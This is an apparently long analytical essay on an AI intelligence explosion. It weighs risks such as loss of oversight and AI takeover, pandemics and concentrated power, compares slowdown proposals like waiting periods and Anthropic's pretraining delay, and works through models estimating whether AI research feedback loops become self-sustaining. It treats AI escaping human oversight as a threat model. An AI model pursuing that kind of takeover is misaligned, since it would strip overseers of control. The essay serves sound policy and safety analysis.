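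An intelligence explosion could also go badly even if AI does exactly what its users ask. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists highly destructive technologies and concentrated power as challenges separate from AI takeover. Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of possible harm: the loss of oversight and control that the six premises are about, dangerous capabilities arriving faster than society can steer or adapt to them, and the collapse of checks on power.

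The people who signed the paper have very different interests in the matter. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) notes that Hinton signed it alongside one of Anthropic's founders and the most senior scientists at OpenAI and Microsoft.

Their best example of capabilities outrunning defences is the contrast between viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both. A virus then copies itself and spreads without further help, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient individually. Suppose that cases of a new disease double every four days. A hundred cases become more than a hundred million in eighty days:

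100 × 2^20 ≈ 105,000,000

An intelligence explosion would speed up design work for both a biological attacker and the defenders, but the attacker needs little else. Even if AI cut the time to design a vaccine from months to an afternoon, factories and clinics would still need their usual time to make and administer it, and each day of delay would do more harm than the one before.

Defenders have a better chance in areas that are mostly digital. AI can find a software fault and write the repair about as fast as it can write an attack, so the two sides might keep pace. But a company may need meetings and approvals before it installs a repair, and an attacker needs neither. A model that can help design a pathogen might also appear before its developers have adequate safeguards against misuse, and fast progress leaves less time to develop those safeguards first.

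Chan and colleagues also mention disruption to the labour market. All of these risks involve a lack of time to adapt. Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before by regulating some and agreeing not to build others, but they would have little opportunity to do either if years of advances came in a few months.

### The collapse of checks on power

Laws, elections, rival companies and rival states limit what any one actor can do, but Chan and colleagues point out that these checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state that went through an intelligence explosion first might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who saw this coming would have a reason to threaten or attack before it happened. An intelligence explosion could therefore lead to war without ever producing a superintelligence.

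Within a country, the danger comes from people with privileged or secret access to the most advanced systems. They could use AI to work out how to persuade particular decision-makers, and so weaken the institutions that are supposed to restrain them. In the longer run, governments may automate important state functions. Seizing power would then require the cooperation of far fewer soldiers and officials than it does today, so fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

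Better alignment would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a would-be dictator needs a perfectly obedient AI. Even if a developer satisfied Good's proviso and kept the machine under control, the outcome would depend on who controlled it.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the two harms may not be severe. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society time to respond. Even a generally superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators before it could change much in the physical world. Advances that help defenders more than attackers could also make the world more stable.

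Capabilities might also spread quickly to competitors, so that no company or state stays far enough ahead to dominate the rest. But measures that prevent domination can make a homemade pandemic more likely, and vice versa. Wide access to powerful AI would help keep power in check, but it would also let more people design a virus. Restricting access to a few trusted organisations would reduce that risk, but it would leave them with more power than anyone else could challenge.

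## The case that it could be made to go well

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risk of losing control of AI depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but other writers, including some who have written at length about the dangers, have supplied arguments.

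### Faster safety research and defences

An intelligence explosion would give safety researchers the same vast supply of AI labour as everyone else. They could use it to search models for hidden aims, write better tests, and repair software faults before an attacker finds them. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Chan and colleagues mention that AI has already found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did.

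Speeding up research doesn't help by itself, because the outcome depends on which kind of research finishes first. Suppose that at today's pace safety research needs five more years and dangerous capabilities need four. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, safety takes six months and dangerous capabilities take just under five months, so safety still finishes second. If Ord is right that self-improvement would speed up the risky work more, the gap would be wider.

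But developers can change the ratio, since they decide how many chips and AI workers each kind of research gets. If they sped up capabilities research only fivefold, dangerous capabilities would take almost ten months to arrive, and the safety work would be ready first.

This sum depends on how much work safety will take, which nobody knows. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project says it doesn't believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous".

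### Warning from uneven progress

People may get some warning if AI's abilities arrive unevenly, with mathematics and hacking well ahead of the rest. One reason to expect this, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that AI can speed up fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics.

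Some warnings have already come. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote that AI agents can now find and exploit faults in real software. Her comment accompanies *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. Amodei changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. In September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. These endorsements show that the people in charge can notice a warning, though keeping to a slower pace is much harder than endorsing one.

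Unfortunately, companies are likely to automate AI research before most other work. Chan and colleagues expect this because the research is mostly digital, has clear measures of success and is the work that AI companies know best. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving AI while still unimpressive at most other things, and the warning would come just as the intelligence explosion began.

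A series of modest advances may also never look alarming enough to act on. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as the point at which AI has automated half of machine learning researchers' labour. That would stop people from arguing about whether the explosion had begun, although they could still disagree about how to measure the share of labour automated.

### Benefits that arrive sooner

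Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If cures are delayed by a few years, people in his father's position will die of diseases they could have survived.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technological progress in a decade. Over the last century, technology raised average incomes by about 1% a year:

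1.01^100 ≈ 2.7

The same amount of progress would therefore multiply incomes by about 2.7 once it had spread through the economy, and abundant AI and robot labour could multiply them much further. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think greater wealth would make a good outcome more likely. Richer societies seem to spend more on safety and fight fewer wars. If the total will be enormous, rivals have less reason to risk everything for a larger share. AI could also make new agreements possible. For instance, most major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but they can't easily check that the others have none.

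Large benefits don't make a good outcome likely, though, and some would come late. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves count drug development among the fields AI would speed up least, so the means to do harm could arrive before new cures.

The benefits are also a weaker argument for haste than they first appear. Suppose they would last a hundred years and have equal value each year. Starting a year late would then lose 1% of the total, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing everything by more than one percentage point. The calculation is different for someone seriously ill, who may die during that year and get none of the benefits. Much of the disagreement about haste is about how much weight to give people alive now relative to everyone who comes later.

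### Which problems can wait

Once a trustworthy AI is better than people at almost everything, it could take over the work of solving the problems that remain. Some people conclude that alignment is the only problem worth working on today. They argue that superintelligence will solve the rest if alignment succeeds, and that nothing else will matter if it fails.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. A chemist who searches by hand for new drugs today will have added little if AI soon does the same search far faster. But they think many other problems need work now, and their reasons amount to a test with three questions:

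1. Will the problem arrive before there is AI that can deal with it?
2. If not, will the best opportunity to deal with it have passed by then?
3. Could work done now bring AI's help sooner, make it better, or give it to more people?

A problem can wait if the answer to all three is no.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers from nanotechnology | Mostly | The technology will probably come late, after AI that can help |
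| A seizure of power by people using AI | No | It could succeed with AI of middling ability, and the winners would then control whatever AI came next |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are setting the precedents now |
| New treaties and institutions | No | Negotiations can take years, and superintelligence may not shorten them much |
| An agreement to share power between countries | No | The winner of a race would no longer have a reason to sign |
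| Governing settlement beyond the Solar System | Partly | A temporary ban on sending probes would leave time to ask AI for advice |

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing to share power. Before either has superintelligence, they promise that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of having all of it, because the gamble leaves it with nothing four times out of five. Both countries can therefore gain by signing, but only while neither knows who will win.

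Governments already have some idea of who is ahead, however. Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones, though rarely by more than six to twelve months, and a government that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning won't accept a half share. The promise would also have to bind a winner whom nobody could punish for breaking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making it credible would be very challenging, and they hope that AI can help.

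The third question of the test also applies to more ordinary problems. Civil servants in sensitive jobs in Britain and the United States can't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. If that doesn't change, good advice during an intelligence explosion might not reach the people who need it. Politicians might also ignore it, since they often choose advisers for their loyalty.

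None of this helps unless someone can build a trustworthy AI, which the pessimists doubt. Mowshowitz wrote in November that he had not seen a plan that could make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027.

### Slowing down on purpose

More time would strengthen most of these arguments. Safety research would have longer to catch up, warnings would arrive earlier relative to the danger, and governments could deal with more of the problems that can't wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

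By late 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which first appeared in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that society would have the option of gaining time, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everybody down together. One signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the idea works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

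Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. For the speed limit, he suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

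annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how such a rule could work in practice. The developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the new model, which starts the clock. Until the time runs out, staff may use that version only for safety testing, though they may continue to train it. The wait could start at ten days and grow to ninety, because some faults, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, take longer to find.

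Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time. The company's rule is looser than annawang's because it forbids only research aimed at improving capabilities. Safety researchers could therefore use each new model two weeks before their colleagues, which would improve the ratio of safety to capabilities research. The disadvantage is that a model would be doing real work before anyone had fully tested it.

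### Why six weeks became three days

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary. Lifland reports that the median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

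The figures differ so much because they measure different delays. One training run starts six weeks later, but dangerous capabilities, which may well come from a later model, arrive only two to three days later. In the meantime, Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods with the models they already have, and they can use those methods when training begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 13% more out of the same chips.

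The company does lose the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that it would have made them 6% faster:

42 days × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

The delay would be longer if the postponed model were a larger advance, and much closer to the full six weeks if it were itself the first dangerous model.

A waiting period applies to every new model and restricts the use of AI in AI research, the process that drives an intelligence explosion. Lifland estimated the effect of applying a wait to every improvement in the models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

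| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | Delay to TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

So a two-week wait, repeated throughout the takeoff, would delay TED-AI by about ten times as much as a single six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities. But the total delay would be less than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, but the estimates in the table are less than half of that. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers carry on with the best model that has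 finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one.

Their figures agree well with Lifland's, but both rest on the same group's modelling, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. They also note that Amodei wrote in September of gaining "an extra year or two". A 60-day wait would gain about four months. Häggström is blunter. He had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed to 85.

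Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. If that work succeeds, the delay will make the next model safer, even though it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

### Rivals who don't slow down

Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial", and commercially it is. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay could halve its lead.

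This also limits what a company can achieve alone. If only the leader stops, the world gains at most the length of its lead before the runner-up catches up. American law could hold back all the American companies, but Chinese companies would still be only six to twelve months behind, so the delay would be at most that long. That is roughly the lower end of the year or two Amodei hoped for, and a delay that long would use up the whole lead.

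Amodei has two answers. He thinks the United States can lengthen its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and that the lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also expects a careful company to influence its competitors. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this, but he replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set a good example, and that rivals will copy the racing too.

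The AI Futures Project thinks solving the problem will take many years, longer than any country's lead could last. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as the United States could go without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

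The choice between them therefore depends mainly on how long safety research will take. If a year is enough, a national slowdown might just work. If it takes ten years, only an agreement that includes China could provide the time, and *Pacing the Frontier* is right that the tools for such an agreement don't yet exist.

A slowdown could also make later progress more sudden. If companies stop training but continue research, better methods accumulate, and progress may jump when training resumes. MacAskill and Moorhouse even suggest that faster progress on algorithms now could help, because it would leave fewer improvements to be found during an intelligence explosion, when everything is moving too fast. This assumes that today's gains don't start the explosion themselves, which was easier to assume when they wrote the paper in 2025 than after METR's report.

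### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI czar, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In September, Sacks had said that companies worried about the pace could slow down on their own, and that product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline AI. Constantin (2026) covers his argument in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

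The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic published the November essay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and a company of its size can pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor. Chan and colleagues, who support government powers to limit the pace, warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

The waiting period, however, is a poor example of regulatory capture. It would apply to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it would mostly restrain the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give those behind them a chance to catch up. Amodei also wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to shield itself would more likely ask for the opposite. Risk assessments and audits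 would favour large companies more than the waiting period would, unless the law exempts developers far behind the frontier.

Sacks's alternative also has a weakness. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, and no court could award damages if the catastrophe destroyed the legal system. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability isn't enough alone. Anthropic's delay partly does what Sacks asked for, since the company slowed some of its work without waiting for a law. But it will have to weigh any longer delay against the progress of competitors that have not promised to do the same.

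## Whether each improvement pays for the next

The time gained by a waiting period depends partly on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Yudkowsky used k to describe that strength, by analogy with a reactor, and economists have since tried to estimate something like it from data. Most start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth.

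### Jones's equation

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The current level of technology. For AI this usually means software efficiency, which doubles when half the computing power is enough for the same result |
| L | The number of researchers at work |
| δ (delta) | A constant for how productive each researcher is |
| λ (lambda) | How much extra researchers help. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work |
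| β (beta) | How quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances |

The rate of improvement is the amount by which A rises in a given time. Dividing it by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same. Each time A doubles, the growth rate falls to 71% of what it was (1/√2 ≈ 0.71), so every doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. This is the same slowdown as in Thorstad's fishing pond. The growth rate stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that, in Jones's account, technology made this possible by allowing the population to grow.

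### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If engineers halve the computing power needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. The amount of research labour is therefore the computing power, C, multiplied by software efficiency:

L = C × A

Putting C × A in place of L in the growth equation gives

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

On a fixed stock of chips, A is the only thing on the right-hand side that changes. A doubling of A now has two effects. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if the first effect is larger, that is, if λ exceeds β. Researchers usually write this condition as

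r = λ/β > 1

and call r the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.2, a doubling of effort brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency. With AI researchers on fixed chips, it also brings 1.2 doublings of the workforce, which is more than enough to pay for the next round. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the difficulty.

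Papers on this subject don't all define r the same way. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A before the division, rather than the usual λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ otherwise. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the usual r is 1.2 and Ord's is 1.1. When β is close to 1, the two are almost identical, so the difference is easy to miss.

### Two futures that start out alike

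Take a fixed stock of chips and suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long:

1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + 0.81 + … ≈ 15 years

The equation therefore has a finite-time singularity after about 15 years. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and the doubling times add up without limit.

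| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the first three doublings | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Time for the first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 6 months | 2 years |
| Time for all further doublings | About 15 years in total | No limit |

After three doublings the two cases differ by only five months, so people measuring progress with ordinary errors might not be able to tell them apart.

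An r slightly above 1 also produces much slower acceleration than the word "explosion" suggests. In the left-hand column, a thousandfold gain in efficiency only doubles the pace. Reaching ten times the starting pace would take more than 13 years and a ten-billion-fold gain, and software might well reach its limits first. Chalmers's speed explosion, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the special case where extra researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1) and ideas never get harder to find (β = 0).

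The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 97% as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take 29 years instead of 15.

As with Chalmers's sum, physical limits would end the growth before it reached infinity. So r has to drop below 1 at some point, and the size of an intelligence explosion depends on how far away that point is.

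### Estimating r from the history of AI

Cunningham and colleagues say that historical studies, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, suggest β is above zero for AI software. Progress by a fixed number of human researchers would therefore slow down. Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that fully automating AI research could still cause a software intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers would not stay fixed.

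Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three branches of AI. They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and compared it with estimates of how fast each branch's software had become more efficient. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models was entirely above 1, at about 1.1 to 3.2. The other two intervals, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, included values below 1.

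These ranges are wide, and they leave out any error in the method itself. Papers are a poor measure of effort because ideas cross between branches of research. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which were inspired largely by work in computer vision, and a count of language papers misses the effort behind that work. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace, which may have stopped being true when reasoning models arrived.

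They therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew by a factor of about 3.7 a year, staff by 2.3, and the efficiency of language-model training by 3. Ho and Whitfill guessed that about two-thirds of research spending went on computing power and a third on people. Using natural logarithms of those growth factors, research effort grew by

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

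and efficiency by 1.1, which makes r

1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

That value of r is just below the threshold of 1. This measure of research effort omits academic research, whose staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the measured growth in effort and so raise r, perhaps above 1.

A larger problem with both measures is that they describe a period when researchers and chips multiplied together, whereas in a software intelligence explosion only the researchers would multiply. If computing power contributes two-thirds of research progress and its quantity stays fixed, extra labour has only a third of the effect, and every estimate of r has to be divided by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6. Whether research depends on chips to that extent is a separate dispute, but if it does, even the most favourable of these central estimates would imply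 a stall.

Chan and colleagues list further errors that could bias estimates of r in either direction. Some improvements, such as the transformer, help much more when a company trains on a large number of chips. Estimates based on past data therefore attribute to software some gains that would not have happened with a fixed stock of chips, so the true r would be lower. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, so the true r would be higher.

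### From r to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how soon full automation might lead to a tenfold pace. Averaging across the three branches gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and the exponent λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold pace requires about eight and a half doublings:

log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5

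The first doubling takes four and a half months, as at present. Adding up nine of them, to be on the safe side, gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues say this depends on r staying at the same level and no other bottleneck appearing.

The λ of 1.40 is strange. It means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, yet in Jones's model, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is reduced to 1, β should probably be reduced too, because when effort and efficiency both grow steadily, we can infer the ratio of λ to β from their growth rates, but little about either number alone. Keeping r at 1.39 then requires a β of 0.72, and progress still accelerates, reaching the tenfold pace after about 23 months, half a year later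 than with the original inputs. If β stayed at 1.01 instead, r would fall to 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear.

The calculation could also underestimate the speed of progress, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers first join the work. Its last few months are the least reliable. With the original inputs, the equation reaches infinity only two months after it reaches the tenfold pace, so some factor it omits must start to limit progress at about that time. The equation omits the generation time, for example, because it assumes that every improvement feeds back into research at once.

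In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means the total that chips and software together have recently produced in a year, though in the explosion software alone would have to produce it. These estimates imply about a 40% chance of compressing between three and ten years of progress, and about a 40% chance of a smaller effect.

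### More researchers or better ones

All these calculations count AI researchers, and none really measures intelligence. If A is efficiency, a rise in A means more copies of the same mind. Ord points out that this is a labour explosion and gives something like a lower bound, because AI could also research how to make itself smarter.

The distinction matters because more copies of a model can't always make up for a lack of ability. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. A small gain in ability might help research more than a large gain in the number of copies, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so r might be lower if output were measured in intelligence.

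Another problem with the data is that existing estimates of r for AI research are based on how efficiently a company can train its models, while the size of its AI workforce depends on how efficiently it can run them. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether the returns are similar for training and running models. They connect the two by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

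### Multiplying around the loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it is now, while people still do much of the research. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models make research more productive, and more productive research leads to better algorithms. Each of these three steps has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. If the result is above 1, the same threshold as for Yudkowsky's k, the acceleration of AI progress sustains itself.

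| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| From research effort to better algorithms | 1 |
| From better algorithms to more capable models | 6.5 |
| From more capable models to research effort | Unknown, but must exceed 0.15 |

The first estimate is also of r, but calculated differently. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1.

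The second comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Across many models, a 1% increase in the computing power used for training has come with a rise of about 0.065 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so doubling algorithmic efficiency would add about 4.5 points.

They had almost no direct evidence for the third step, so they asked how large it would have to be. Suppose that a model one point better raises research productivity by 15%. Algorithmic efficiency then rises by 15% too, and capability by

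0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1 point

which pays for the next point. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. On this model, the loop would sustain itself if switching from one to the other made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 9% a point:

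4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

So each point produced about six-tenths of another. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, a k of 0.59 would multiply the effect of an outside push, such as a larger budget, by about 2.4 before it died away, which is a substantial boost but not an explosion.

### How firm the 9% and the 15% are

Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. According to METR's *Notes*, METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that coding agents alone had plausibly made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast. He based this on the amount of code Anthropic's staff were merging. A gain of exactly two would mean about 4% per point.

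Making researchers faster also speeds up only part of the research. If labour counts for a third, as Ho and Whitfill guessed for OpenAI, even the fourfold gain adds only about 3% a point. That would leave the loop about five times too weak, at the lower end of Naam's range of five to ten.

An average can hide a rising trend, however. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the first eight of the 16 points made engineers only 20% faster and the last eight did the rest. Each recent point would then have added

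(4 / 1.2)^(1/8) ≈ 1.16

or 16%, slightly above the threshold, although the average was still 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of training. If research effort grew as they assumed, the return to research would then be 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, below the 9% estimate. But effort may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort had grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would be 23%. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore weak evidence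 that the loop is below 1, and is mainly useful for identifying which quantities to measure.

### Why one calculation gives an explosion and the other doesn't

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation, and describe a tenfold pace within a year and a half. Cunningham and colleagues measure today's partial loop and find that it can't sustain itself. Whitfill worked on the research behind both results, which are compatible because they concern different degrees of automation.

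The difference shows up in the last two steps of the loop. Under full automation, doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, so research effort rises by the same percentage as efficiency. Those two steps then multiply to 1, and the strength of the loop is simply r. Today people still do part of the work, and even on the generous 9% figure the two steps multiply to only 0.59. The two papers also use different values of r, which gives four combinations:

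| | Today's loop | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research of 1, from Cunningham and colleagues | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Return to research of 1.39, the average behind Chan and colleagues' calculation | 0.81 | 1.39 |

Both figures for today's loop are below 1, so even people who expect a later explosion should expect the loop to be weak now. But automation alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. With a return of 1, a fully automated loop would only just sustain itself, and any shortage of computing power for experiments would push it below the threshold.

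If the higher return is correct, the loop could become self-sustaining well before people stop taking part in it. Each point of capability would need to yield a gain of 11% instead of 15%, not much more than the 9% estimate. Chan and colleagues cite the calibration and accept that productivity gains had not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Loops that run through money

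Sales could supplement a software loop that is too weak by itself. More capable models bring in more revenue, which buys chips and data that make the next models more capable. In the fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of these economic loops to that of the software loop, and the total has to exceed 1. If the software loop's strength were 0.59, the economic loops would need to add about 0.4.

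Nobody has yet estimated how strong these economic loops are. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors supply much of the money they spend, so whether a better model leads to a bigger budget depends on what investors expect. AI's effect on the wider economy was still small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. Economic loops are also slower than software loops, because companies have to build data centres. An acceleration that depended on sales would therefore leave more time to respond than one in software alone.

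### Acceleration that doesn't last or doesn't spread

A loop can pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help with some parts of building a model more than others, and they expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose that two necessary processes each use half of the computing power. If AI makes one of them need almost none, total efficiency nearly doubles and then stops rising until somebody improves the other. Some parts also have little room to improve. Code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double its performance.

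An acceleration could also stay narrow, as in Chalmers's case of an AI that gets better at programming but not at science or politics. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, because other work is often harder to check or lacks data. A narrow acceleration could still spread, for instance if the system discovered how to learn from very few examples.

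### Fast progress is a poor test

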